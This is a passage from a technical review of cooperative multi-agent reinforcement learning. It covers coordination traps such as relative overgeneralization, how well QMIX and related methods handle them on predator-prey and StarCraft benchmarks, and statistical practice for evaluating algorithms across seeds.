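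Several exploration methods scored lower, as did the best of an equal number of ordinary training runs. The comparison used three seeds and did not include the original game with only the penalty removed. The third row of the table suggests that the penalty is not the whole problem, because agents trained with a larger penalty but apples worth less did better than agents trained on the original rewards.

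#### Escalation

In Escalation, one cell of the grid lights up. If both agents step on it, each earns 1 and a neighbouring cell lights up next. If only one does, that agent loses 0.9 times the number of consecutive steps they have taken together. Tang and colleagues write in their main text that the light then moves to a random cell, but in their appendix that the game ends. If we count only the next step's reward, continuing has a positive expected reward when the partner continues more than 47% of the time after one joint step, and more than 90% of the time after ten. Stopping together after any number of steps is an equilibrium.

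Agents trained with the penalty set to zero learned the strategy that was also best under the original rewards, without any fine-tuning. This is close to a zero-penalty control and shows that the agents could follow the light together.

#### Agar.io

The third task is a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents hunt small scripted cells that can outrun them. Surrounding the prey together works better than hunting alone, but the larger agent may eat its partner. The risk of cooperating is therefore betrayal, whereas in a plain stag hunt it is that the partner doesn't join the hunt.

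In the standard setting, an agent loses reward when it loses mass. In the aggressive setting it doesn't. The table shows the average reward and the number of joint hunts per episode:

| Training | Standard: reward | Standard: joint hunts | Aggressive: reward | Aggressive: joint hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several ordinary runs | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with an exploration bonus | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
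| Randomized rewards, then fine-tuned | 4.3 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 2.0 |

In the standard setting, agents under ordinary training typically began to hunt together occasionally. Then one ate the other by chance, received a large bonus and became aggressive, and eventually the two kept apart. In the best of several ordinary runs, though, agents hunted together about as often as those trained with randomized rewards, so randomization has a modest advantage in this setting.

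The much larger gain in the aggressive setting is partly an artefact of the rules. An agent loses no reward when it is eaten, so two agents can raise their scores by feeding parts of themselves to each other. The best pair did this in addition to hunting together.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

An agent that always hunts will do badly among foragers, so Tang and colleagues also trained a Monster-Hunt agent with a mixture of partners. With a new partner that cooperated, the agent made about 21 joint catches per episode. With a new partner that only ate apples, it made about 3 joint catches and ate 14 apples. The test partners were new, but they used the same four broad strategies as the training partners.

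Melting Pot, a set of test environments from DeepMind, mainly tests how agents perform with unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained groups of agents together, then placed some of them among bots they had never met, with no further learning. In Melting Pot's stag hunt, eight agents collect "stag" and "hare" items and confront one another with a beam. The mix of items an agent carries determines its strategy. Two stag players earn 4 each, a hare player always earns 2, and a stag player who meets a hare player earns 0.

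The tipping point for these payoffs is exactly 50%, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. But the 2021 rules also remove the lower earner in each encounter for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. When a stag player meets a hare player, the stag player is always the one removed, so stag is riskier than the payoffs alone make it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) removes both players after every encounter.

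The table shows average returns in 2021 for three learning methods, each in a selfish version and a prosocial one that learned from the whole group's reward:

| Method | With its training group | Among stag players | Among hare players | Among conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 39.3 |
| A3C, prosocial | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| OPRE, selfish | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
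| OPRE, prosocial | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 26.8 | 29.8 | 20.8 | 33.0 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 25.4 | 18.1 | 3.7 | 25.7 |

The conditional cooperators play stag until a partner plays hare, and then play hare for the rest of the episode. Prosocial OPRE had the best score with its training group and the worst with hare players. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learned only to cooperate, so partners who didn't cooperate could exploit them.

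That doesn't explain why prosocial agents also did worse among stag players, where cooperating was right. In training they earned just as much from other agents' encounters, so perhaps they had little reason to seek out their own, which were the only ones the test counted. Leibo and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences mean little, but all three prosocial versions did worse than their selfish counterparts with every kind of unfamiliar partner. The selfish agents also had room to improve, since agents trained directly on these tests scored between 54 and 66.

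*Melting Pot 2.0* adds partners that forgive the agent for choosing hare once, partners that copy the agent's last move, and partners that start by choosing hare but begin to cooperate if punished. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six Melting Pot games, including the stag hunt, with five for training and one for testing.

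### Language models and cautious learners

Two studies from 2026 examine cooperation with unfamiliar partners in related games, though neither uses a stag hunt. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents repeatedly chose between two options and earned points only when their choices differed. Pairs scored the maximum of 75 when one agent reasoned exactly one level deeper about its partner than the other did, and averaged between 0 and 22 otherwise. The agents received no training on the game and lost no points when their choices matched. Because they failed to coordinate between two equally good outcomes, the results provide little evidence about how language models would handle the risk of hunting alone.

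In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be cautious about their partners. They reversed the sign of the risk parameter in the optimistic objective that Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, so low rewards count for more than high ones. A larger value of the parameter, here called τ, means more caution. In their games, agents share a reward, but each receives a penalty for its own effort. Ordinary independent learners consistently settled on outcomes in which one agent did less than its share, but cautious learners did not. The cautious learners also worked better with new partners, including in a small test with language models.

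Caution helps in those games because contributing is safer than idling, since an idle agent's worst outcome is that its partner stops working too. In a stag hunt, foraging is safer, so setting τ to 1 would raise the tipping point from 75% to about 97% for the payoffs in this section's first table.

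## The StarCraft benchmark, which does not set this trap

Researchers often test new methods for cooperative teams on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019. SMAC consists of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the team tries to destroy an enemy force that the game controls. The maps are graded easy, hard or super hard. VDN can win the easy ones, but in the original tests VDN and QMIX won no battles on three of the super hard maps.

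Several later methods loosened QMIX's condition that raising one agent's estimate must never lower the joint value, and their reported win rates on SMAC were higher. The improvement can be attributed to loosening this condition only if SMAC's battles contain payoffs that the condition makes hard to learn.

### Little gain from pairwise values

Böhmer and colleagues tested deep coordination graphs on six maps from the StarCraft benchmark, SMAC. These graphs can give a joint action by two agents its own value, which let them solve predator-prey at penalties where VDN failed. If StarCraft posed the same problem, the graphs should have beaten VDN there too. When both methods had an extra estimate based on the full state of the battle, they did equally well on every map except an easy one on which seven Zealots face 32 Banelings. The researchers concluded that SMAC probably doesn't suffer much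 from relative overgeneralization.

Böhmer and colleagues' test could have missed some benefits of coordination. On a map with eight enemies, each agent has 13 actions, so each pair has 169 combinations, and the full version of the method learned their values poorly. They used a compressed version that multiplies one number for each agent's action. Such a product can represent a bonus for one particular combination, such as a joint catch, but not a bonus for attacking the same target whichever of the eight it is. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the benchmark lacks a hunting-style trap than that pairwise values have no use there.

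### Why one wrong action costs so little

Tao and colleagues attribute the result to SMAC's reward function. A team earns reward for the damage it inflicts, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. On the map 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers fight five Zealots, which each have 100 points of health and a 50-point shield. The maximum return is 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for victory, so damage makes up 75% of it. If one agent chooses badly on one step, the team loses some of that agent's damage, and the battle continues from almost the same position. In the hunting task, by contrast, one missing partner turns a reward of 10 into a penalty.

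Even when units do better by concentrating their fire, the best choice can look best on average. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with two agents facing three enemies, of which A is already weakened. The numbers show relative advantages rather than measured rewards:

| | Agent 2 attacks A | Attacks B | Attacks C | Does not attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 attacks A** | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
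| **Attacks B** | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| **Attacks C** | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Does not attack** | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

This payoff is non-monotonic, since an agent should attack B if its partner does. But against a partner that chooses at random, the average payoff is 0.875 for attacking A, 0.775 for attacking B or C, and −1.225 for not attacking. Learners that judge actions by their averages will both attack A, which is the coordinated optimum. A non-monotonic payoff is therefore not enough to cause relative overgeneralization.

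The default rewards also leave out the cost that would make a lone attack dangerous. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *UneVEn*, write that SMAC's designers had QMIX in mind and deliberately dropped any punishment for losing one's own units. (This is a different group from the Gupta and colleagues who introduced the top-K selection game.)

### Retesting QMIX with better settings

In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) suspected that the newer methods led because of implementation details. Published comparisons were inconsistent. For example, QPLEX beat QMIX in one paper and lost to it in another.

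They first tuned QMIX separately for each of 15 maps. They replaced the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the network, with a faster one called Adam, and collected experience from eight battles in parallel. They also changed how far the learning targets looked ahead, the amount of stored experience, the size of the network and the length of the exploration period. The table shows the median win rates on the six maps where QMIX had the most to gain:

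| Map | Grade | QMIX before tuning | QMIX after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | Super hard | 0% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | Super hard | 0% | 93% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Super hard | 3% | 93% |
| 27m_vs_30m | Super hard | 56% | 100% |
| 8m_vs_9m | Hard | 84% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | Hard | 84% | 90% |

On the other nine maps, QMIX already won at least 96% of battles and reached 100% after tuning. QMIX kept its restriction throughout, so the restriction can't have caused the zeros. On 6h_vs_8z, lengthening the exploration period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38%, but lengthening it to a million made learning collapse.

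Hu and colleagues then gave the competing methods the same kind of search. They chose one general group of settings per method, using two maps, and tested it on nine hard and super hard maps with five runs each. The averages below come from their published win rates:

| Method | All nine maps | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.3% | 75% | 96.8% |
| Qatten | 92.7% | 62% | 96.5% |
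| QPLEX | 91.9% | 68% | 94.9% |
| VDN | 90.4% | 43% | 96.4% |
| Weighted QMIX | 89.8% | 56% | 94.0% |

Qatten is a variant of QMIX with a restriction about as strong. The less restricted methods, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX, did no better than QMIX. Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that performance gets worse as the restriction weakens, which the table supports less well. VDN has the tightest restriction but finished behind QPLEX overall, and most of the differences come from a single map that was also one of the two used for tuning. LICA, an unrestricted method, came last in their ranking with an average of 24%, but it is a policy-gradient method and differs from QMIX in many other ways.

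A second experiment isolates the effect of the restriction much better. RIIT and VMIX are policy-gradient methods whose critics combine the agents' estimates as QMIX does. Their agents don't use the critic to choose actions, so the restriction is optional. Removing one absolute-value operation from the network lifts it. Both methods learned StarCraft faster with the restriction, and RIIT also learned a continuous predator-prey task faster with it.

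### A predator-prey score of 40

Hu and colleagues also tested the methods on a grid version of predator-prey. QMIX scored 40, while VDN, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX each scored 39. The best possible return in the standard eight-agent task is 40, and the paper's overall averages are correct only if 40 counts as 100%. Yet VDN and QMIX had both scored 0 on the standard task at P = 2.

Whether these results conflict depends on the penalty, which neither the paper's main text nor its appendix states. The paper specifies only that two predators must catch the prey at the same time to earn a reward, which is true at any penalty, including zero. If P was 0, a score of 40 is unremarkable, because even VDN does well on the task without a penalty.

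If P was 2, the score would show that tuning can help QMIX overcome a mild trap. Tao and colleagues found this when they changed only QMIX's exploration. At P = 2, QMIX failed when the exploration rate fell over 50,000 steps, but learned to catch prey when the rate fell over a million steps or stayed at 100%. The slower schedule keeps the exploration rate above 71%, the level needed to make catching worthwhile at this penalty, for about 300,000 steps instead of 15,000. This result also supports the view that a short exploration period caused many of the failures at small penalties.

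At P = 5, where no exploration rate is high enough, QMIX failed even with the longer exploration. A score of 40 at that penalty would contradict the other results. Because the penalty isn't stated, the score doesn't show whether QMIX copes with relative overgeneralization.

### Harmless restriction or missing test?

The retest can be read as showing that QMIX's restriction is harmless in practice and may even help. The experiments with RIIT and VMIX are good evidence for this on StarCraft, because they changed only the restriction. Hu and colleagues suggest that the restriction keeps the network from searching through functions the task doesn't need. If a task rewards each agent's contribution separately, there is little reason to give up QMIX for a more flexible method.

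The other reading is that SMAC never tested the restriction on tasks where it matters. Being able to represent the trap doesn't help a method when the payoffs don't contain one. QMIX fails on the 8/−12 table, so payoffs where the restriction matters do exist, and tuning on StarCraft doesn't change that result.

The two readings are compatible, and Hu and colleagues largely accept both. They argue that StarCraft suits QMIX because the team can divide the rewards for damage among its members, and they call such tasks *purely cooperative*. They classify a table that gives 12 when both agents choose A and −12 when only one does as a different kind of task, and say that less restricted methods might suit it better. The retest undermines the use of higher StarCraft scores as proof that loosening the restriction improved coordination.

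They suggest changing the −12 in the 12/−12 table to −0.5, after which QMIX chooses correctly. This is sensible if the designer invented the penalty and it represents no real loss. As a test of QMIX, however, the changed table is a near-zero-penalty control, because it removes the difficulty QMIX would have to overcome.

Flexible methods can also do badly on StarCraft for reasons unrelated to what they can represent. Tao and colleagues ran Weighted QMIX without Hu and colleagues' tuning, and it did much worse than QMIX on 3s_vs_5z. Replacing its joint-value network and changing how the agents explored reduced the gap. Tao and colleagues add that giving some experience less weight is like throwing part of it away, which is wasteful when there is no trap to avoid.

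### Punishing losses in StarCraft

Gupta and colleagues tried to put the trap into StarCraft by subtracting reward when the team's own units are damaged or die. A loss weight sets the size of the penalty. At 0.5, damage to the team's own units counts half as much as damage to the enemy, and at 1 it counts equally.

At a loss weight of 0.5, VDN and QMIX still won almost every battle on the maps tested. At a weight of 1, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX all failed on many maps. One of these maps was 8m, which has eight Marines on each side and is rated easy in SMAC. UneVEn, the method Gupta and colleagues propose, outperformed all five on every map tested.

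A rough calculation suggests why raising the weight on damage suffered from 0.5 to 1 matters so much. Ignoring the bonus for victory, a team at 0.5 breaks even when it suffers twice the damage it inflicts, while at 1 it has to inflict as much as it suffers. Untrained teams usually lose badly, so at the higher weight they get negative rewards from their early battles and may learn to avoid fighting before they learn to fight well.

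This punishment applies to every loss, whether the unit was fighting alone or alongside its team, so it is not quite a solo penalty. A single commander controlling all the units would also start by losing battles. The failures at a loss weight of 1 may therefore combine relative overgeneralization with an ordinary local optimum. A single-controller test would help separate the two but would be hard to run, since eight units with 13 actions each have about 800 million joint actions. Win rates alone also don't show whether the losing teams ran away, attacked one at a time or fought badly.

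### Learning from milder penalties

UneVEn makes agents practise on easier versions of a task while they learn the real one. Its network predicts how often each rewarded or punished event, such as a joint catch or a failed attempt, will happen. Multiplying those predictions by the events' rewards gives the value of an action, so the same network can evaluate the action under any penalty.

At the start of each episode, UneVEn draws several related tasks at random, with rewards close to those of the real task. Some have a smaller penalty, and the agents learn to coordinate on these first. In the more successful version, agents then explore by following whichever task has the highest estimated value, which is usually one they have already solved. They therefore attempt the coordinated action together more often. Once partners join in often enough to pass the tipping point, the real task becomes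 learnable too. For two hunters, Gupta and colleagues derive the same tipping point as the formula for payoff tables.

In a harder predator-prey task, eight agents hunt three prey, and at least three agents must catch at the same time to earn a reward of 1. Without a penalty, VDN, QMIX and the newer methods all solved the task. VDN still succeeded at a penalty of 0.004 but failed at 0.008, which is less than 1% of the reward for a catch. QMIX, QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX also failed at 0.008 and above, while UneVEn succeeded at every penalty up to 0.016.

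These penalties are small, but the payoff-table formula also gives a low threshold, about 0.067 for three agents with five actions each. That figure assumes all three are next to the prey. In the actual task, an agent can also attempt a catch when it is alone with the prey, and a failed attempt doesn't end the episode, so penalties can accumulate over as many as 800 steps.

Agents trained with UneVEn at a penalty of 0.004 also coped with penalties of up to 1 without further training. They made about 1.75 failed attempts per episode at a penalty of 0.2 and 1.2 at a penalty of 1, so they became somewhat more careful as the penalty rose. Policies from VDN and Weighted QMIX did not transfer this way. UneVEn has an advantage, though, because the programmer tells it which events earn or lose reward and how much each is worth.

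*CURO* uses a simpler sequence. The agents first train with little or no penalty until they coordinate, then move to the real task, keeping their network and stored experience. If they still fail, they practise with a slightly larger penalty and try again. The stored experience contains successful joint catches. Without it, the many failed attempts at the start of the real task can quickly undo what the network has learned.

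With this training, QMIX solved the standard predator-prey task at P = 2. It also solved a version with 16 predators and 16 prey in which each catch requires three agents. Weighted QMIX and QPLEX failed on that version. *CURO* also reports improvements on StarCraft maps with strong relative overgeneralization.

QMIX succeeds at P = 2 after the practice even though its restriction is unchanged, so the restriction alone does not prevent coordination at this penalty. Tao and colleagues' analysis supports this. For two hunters at P = 2, joint catching is a stable point for an ideal version of QMIX at any exploration rate, but joint waiting also becomes stable when exploration is low. Which of the two QMIX reaches depends on how training begins.

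### What SMACv2 changed

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues) revises the benchmark by randomizing unit types and starting positions, so a team can't succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves. This makes it a better test of whether agents respond to what they see.

SMACv2 keeps the original reward design. Tao and colleagues found that MRVF, their multi-round method, earned slightly higher returns than QMIX on SMACv2 and won about as often. They attribute the small gap to the reward design, which leaves the payoff almost monotonic. They also found that the method with the higher return did not always win more battles, so the result of a comparison on SMACv2 can depend on whether a paper reports returns or win rates.

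## What the tasks share and how to compare algorithms on them

The table below compares the main tasks, including the version of StarCraft that penalizes losses. Payoffs are per decision or per step unless stated otherwise, and the best payoff is in parentheses.

| Task | Who is paid | What is punished | Safe payoff (best) | What sets the difficulty | Noisy rewards | Zero-penalty control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
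| Climbing game | Team | A with B: −30 | 7 (11) | Fixed entries | In later versions | No |
| Penalty game | Team | A with C: −P | 2 (10) | P | No | Yes |
| 8/−12 table | Team | A alone: −12 | 0 (8) | Fixed entries | No | No |
| Firefighting gridworld | Team | Explosive with extinguisher: −1 | 0.6 (0.8) | Noise, sight of the partner's choice | Yes | No |
| Standard predator-prey | Team | Catching alone: −P | 0 (10 per catch) | P, length of exploration | No | Yes |
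| Penalized navigation | Team | One disc in the circle: −P | −1.2 (0) | P, radius, number of agents | No | Partial |
| Particle Gather | Team | One particle at the landmark: −2 | 0 (5) | Control split by axis | No | No |
| Max of Two Quadratics | Team | No rule, but a valley between hills | 0 (10) | Width of the better hill | No | No penalty to remove |
| Differential game | Team | No rule, but a belt of zero reward | 0.3 (1) | Width of the peak, number of agents | In one test | No penalty to remove |
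| Banded half-cheetah | Team | Speeds from 0.7 to 0.8: −9 | −7 (−2) | Depth of the band | No | No |
| Monster-Hunt | Each agent separately | Meeting the monster alone: −2 | 2 per apple (5) | Penalty, value of apples | No | No |
| StarCraft with punished losses | Team | Damage to own units, deaths | About 0 for not fighting (victory) | Weight on losses | No | In effect, the ordinary reward |

In most of these tasks, the best payoff requires several agents to change their behaviour together, and an agent that changes alone earns less than if it had not changed. There is also a safe, lower payoff that an agent still receives when a partner makes mistakes. Early in training, agents act more or less at random, so an agent that tries for the best payoff seldom has partners who join in.

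The evidence is weakest in the last column, because only the penalty game and predator-prey have a full zero-penalty control. Researchers could run one in most of the other tasks by changing a single number.

### Punishing a lone agent or a region

The 8/−12 table, predator-prey and navigation have a solo penalty, which a single controller choosing for every agent would easily avoid. On the 8/−12 table, it could try each of the nine joint actions once and keep the one worth 8. The half-cheetah's penalized range of speeds would also hinder a single controller, so a team's failure there may not be a coordination problem.

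In the climbing game and the firefighting gridworld, the penalty for playing A alone depends on which of the safer actions the partner picks. The penalty is 30 if the partner picks B and zero if the partner picks C, so A's average payoff depends on how often partners explore B as well as how often they explore A.

Two tasks with the same P can also penalize the same impatience very differently, because a disc receives a penalty on every step it waits in the circle, while a hunter can wait beside the prey without penalty.

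In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) define a coordination failure as one that comes from incompatible choices among the agents rather than from one agent's inability to act well. A low return can't separate the two, and they acknowledge that this limits their own test, which counts a return below a set threshold as a failure. To find likely failures, they look for starting positions from which agents with a shared reward expect very different returns.

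That method would probably miss relative overgeneralization. Two hunters who have both learned to wait have made compatible choices, and both correctly expect a return of 0. The threshold wouldn't reveal the failure either, because it is based on the trained team's own usual returns, and a team that always earns 0 never does worse than usual. A researcher needs to know the coordinated optimum to detect the failure.

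### Runs that end solved or stuck

When a task has a tipping point, runs tend to end in one of two outcomes. If partners play A slightly more often than the tipping point, A looks better, so everyone plays it more and it looks better still. If they play it slightly less often, the same feedback leads everyone to play it less. The reconstructed scores for the climbing game and the navigation task suggest that few runs finish in between.

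An average then describes a result that no run produced. Suppose that the coordinated optimum of some task returns 100 and the safe equilibrium 20, and that a researcher trains two methods with eight seeds each:

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 100, 100, 100, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 51, 51, 52 |
| Mean with 95% confidence interval | 50 ± 35 | 50 ± 1 |
| Median | 20 | 50 |
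| Runs that found the optimum | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

X sometimes solves the task and Y never does, but their means are equal, so X only looks noisier. Someone who trains X five times and keeps the best team has about a 90% chance of getting a score of 100. The lower end of X's interval is 15, which is lower than the score of any run.

A success rate needs its own confidence interval, which is wide when there are few seeds. For three successes in eight runs, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, extends from 14% to 69%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds and reported Wilson intervals. When every run succeeds, the interval's upper end is 100% and its lower end is 93% for 50 runs, 72% for ten, 68% for eight and 57% for five.

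Comparing two methods is harder still. Suppose X solves the task in three runs of eight and a rival solves it in five. If the two methods were equally good, and eight of the 16 runs succeeded, chance would produce a gap at least this large 62% of the time. It would produce a gap at least as large as two successes against six 13% of the time. One against seven would be convincing, because chance would produce a gap that large only 1% of the time. To have a good chance of telling a 40% success rate from an 80% one, a researcher needs between 20 and 30 runs of each method.

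Measurements from *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, show the same problem in single-agent learning. The confidence interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because a run occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. With method X, three runs would all give similar results about 30% of the time, usually because all three had failed.

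Counting successes requires a definition of success, preferably fixed before training. Return alone may not be enough, because in predator-prey at P = 2, a team that never hunts scores 0, and so does a team that makes one joint catch and five lone attempts.

Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, recommend reporting such events alongside the return. In a foraging game where some food takes several agents to lift, they count failed attempts to lift it. Across their three environments, some policies with nearly identical returns coordinated quite differently. For hunting tasks, the equivalent would be to count joint catches and lone attempts per episode.

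### Settings that change who gets past the tipping point

The tipping point depends only on the payoffs, the number of agents and how many of them an attempt needs. Other choices affect how long partners stay above it during training and how much the network learns in that time. These choices can let a method withstand a larger penalty before it starts to fail, without giving it a better way to coordinate.

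Exploration is the clearest case, since a longer schedule was enough for QMIX to learn predator-prey at P = 2.

The number of network updates matters for the same reason. On the short schedule at P = 2, catching beside a partner is worthwhile for only about 75 episodes. A program that updates the network after every episode makes about 75 updates in that time, while one that plays eight episodes in parallel before each update makes only nine. On StarCraft, Hu and colleagues found that running fewer battles in parallel allowed more updates from the same amount of experience and improved performance, but made training slower and less stable.

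Tuning can reverse the ranking of algorithms. In *CRAX*, changing one setting that limits the size of each policy update raised three methods' scores on one task from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had been beating them.

When each run either solves the task or gets stuck, tuning can also make a method look better by luck. Suppose a method solves a task in 30% of runs whatever its settings. If its designers try 20 settings with three seeds each, they have a 42% chance of finding one that succeeds all three times and a 99% chance of finding one that succeeds at least twice. A baseline with the same success rate but only one setting has a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice in three seeds. Testing the chosen setting on new seeds removes this advantage.

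Starting values can decide the outcome before any learning takes place. If two agents on the 8/−12 table start with every estimate at 0, never explore, and break ties by picking the first action in the list, the order of the list determines what they play. If A comes first, both play A on the first step, receive 8 and keep playing A. If a safe action comes first, both play it forever and receive 0. Exploration would weaken the effect. Subtracting a constant from every reward, as Zhu and colleagues did in the differential game, also has its effect by changing how the starting values compare with the rewards.

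The rule for breaking ties between actions changed which method did better in one comparison. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) compared independent Q-learning with central Q-learning, which keeps one table of joint actions for each team. Two predators chased two prey under six combinations of speed and stamina. The usual code for independent learners breaks ties by taking the first action, while the code for central learners breaks them at random. With these defaults on an 8 × 8 grid, independent teams finished episodes sooner in five of the six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, central teams finished sooner in five.

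Ties mattered so much because the agents had seen so little of the larger grid. Their estimates started at zero and most rewards were negative, so they rated untried actions highest. After 200,000 episodes, independent learners had never tried their top-rated action in 51–82% of the situations they met, and central learners in 87–94%. Both types of learner had already passed a check that they played better than random agents. Atif and Atif note that exact ties are rare in neural networks, so this artefact may not carry over to them, though the lack of experience might.

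### The 2022 protocol and current practice

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often the agents were evaluated or over how many episodes. Around 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, which tests what a component of a method contributes by removing it.

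They also found that published scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed widely. The version of the game and the length of training explained part of the difference, but some remained even between papers whose reported details all matched.

Their proposed protocol has these defaults:

- Train with ten seeds, for 2 million steps if the method reuses stored experience and 20 million if it doesn't.
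- Evaluate every 10,000 steps over 32 episodes, and report the mean return with a 95% confidence interval.
- Test the best joint policy found during training over 320 episodes.
- Rescale each task's returns so that the lowest among the compared algorithms becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
- Combine tasks with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores, and estimate its uncertainty by resampling the runs.
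- Give every baseline the same tuning budget, and publish the settings, code and raw results.

The protocol would have improved most of the experiments on coordination traps, few of which used ten seeds. Publishing raw results would have been especially useful, because readers could have counted successes directly. But three of its defaults suit these tasks badly.

Rescaling returns by the best and worst algorithm can make a tiny difference look large when every algorithm has failed to coordinate. In the penalty game at P = 25, eight algorithms in the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues returned 50.00 and MADDPG returned 49.97. All nine had converged to the safe equilibrium, but after rescaling the eight would score 1 and MADDPG about 0. A better scale for a task with known payoffs sets the safe equilibrium at 0 and the coordinated optimum at 1.

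In a trap task, the interquartile mean can discard the only runs that found the optimum. With eight seeds on a single task, it drops the two best and two worst runs, so two successes look the same as none and six look the same as eight. Dropping extreme scores is useful in ordinary benchmarks, where one outlier can distort an average.

Some learners in the navigation task learned to coordinate and then stopped. Testing only the best policy found during training can hide this. Reporting the final policy's results as well would reveal it.

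Practice in 2025 and 2026 is still mixed. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) follows much of the protocol, with ten seeds and 32 evaluation episodes at each of 20 points in training. *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a method based on agents' influence on one another, uses five seeds. *MAGIC* and *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both answer yes to a reporting checklist item that asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, so a paper can answer yes with only five seeds.

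Average scores from five runs per task are weak evidence of improvement. In earlier work on Atari games, summarized in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparing these averages made a change that added only random noise look like an improvement about half the time.

Newer work has shifted from statistics to what the tasks demand. Tessera and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, on 37 widely used scenarios from suites that researchers use to study teamwork, often with hidden information. Memory improved the agents' returns in only 16 scenarios. In 24, the agents' simultaneous actions depended on one another even after accounting for their current observations.

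These probes describe what trained agents do, as Tessera and colleagues stress, so they can miss the coordination that a trap task requires. For example, IPPO and MAPPO agents in the penalty game at P = 25 play B on every step. Actions that never vary can't depend on each other, so the probe would detect no coordination.

### When the designers of a method also design its test

Many of these tasks come from papers that also proposed a new method. The QTRAN paper introduced the 8/−12 payoff table and the first grid version of predator-prey, and the deep coordination graphs paper introduced the standard version of predator-prey. The firefighting gridworld was introduced with negative update intervals, penalized navigation with MaxMax, and the random risk-reward games with MRVF. In each case, the new method performed best or close to best.

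This should make readers cautious even if everyone acted in good faith. Designers know which difficulty their method handles, and they can choose a penalty large enough that the baselines fail but small enough that their own method succeeds. The task may also satisfy an assumption the method needs, as the firefighting rewards do for negative update intervals. And the new agents may have information that the baselines lack, such as their partners' provisional choices.

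Selecting which tasks to report can also bias results on a shared benchmark. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft experiments, in which QMIX beat VDN across 14 maps. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, as is common, QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN learned faster. They recommend that environment designers fix a compulsory set of tasks, so that researchers testing new methods can't choose tasks after seeing the results.

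The usual defence of diagnostic tasks is that each is supposed to isolate one fault. A researcher who claims to have fixed relative overgeneralization has to test the method where that fault occurs, and it doesn't occur in ordinary StarCraft. This is a good defence, but success on such a task justifies only the claim that a method overcomes a particular obstacle under stated conditions, not that the method is better in general or that the obstacle is common.

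Some experiments are more trustworthy than others. Böhmer and colleagues showed that VDN did as well as their own method when they removed the penalty. Several later groups tested other methods on Böhmer's task with the same penalty. Tao and colleagues enlarged their random games until MRVF also struggled. If designers never report a failure of their new method, readers can't tell how far its success extends.

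Cardei and colleagues took another precaution by pairing their own testbed with two built by other researchers. Atif and Atif recorded twelve time-stamped predictions before measuring how well their trained agents coordinated. Of the eleven they report verdicts on, the results supported three, contradicted five and left the other three unsettled or only partly supported. This record makes it unlikely that they chose their predictions after seeing the data.

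### Does success carry over to other tasks?

A change that helps predators on a small grid can slow them down on a larger one. In Atif and Atif's study, central learners normally chose actions by averaging over what the partner might do. In a variant, both predators instead took their parts of the joint action with the highest estimated value. On a 5 × 5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, the variant cut the time to make two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the 8 × 8 grid, it made the predators 6–15% slower in every setting.

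The likely reason is that the team had seldom tried the joint actions it rated highest. It had never tried its highest-rated joint action in 14–27% of the situations it met on the small grid and in 80–94% of those on the large one. A single predator could capture prey in this task and there was no solo penalty, so the result is not direct evidence about the trap. But a method that escapes the trap by searching for the best joint action may have the same difficulty when the table grows.

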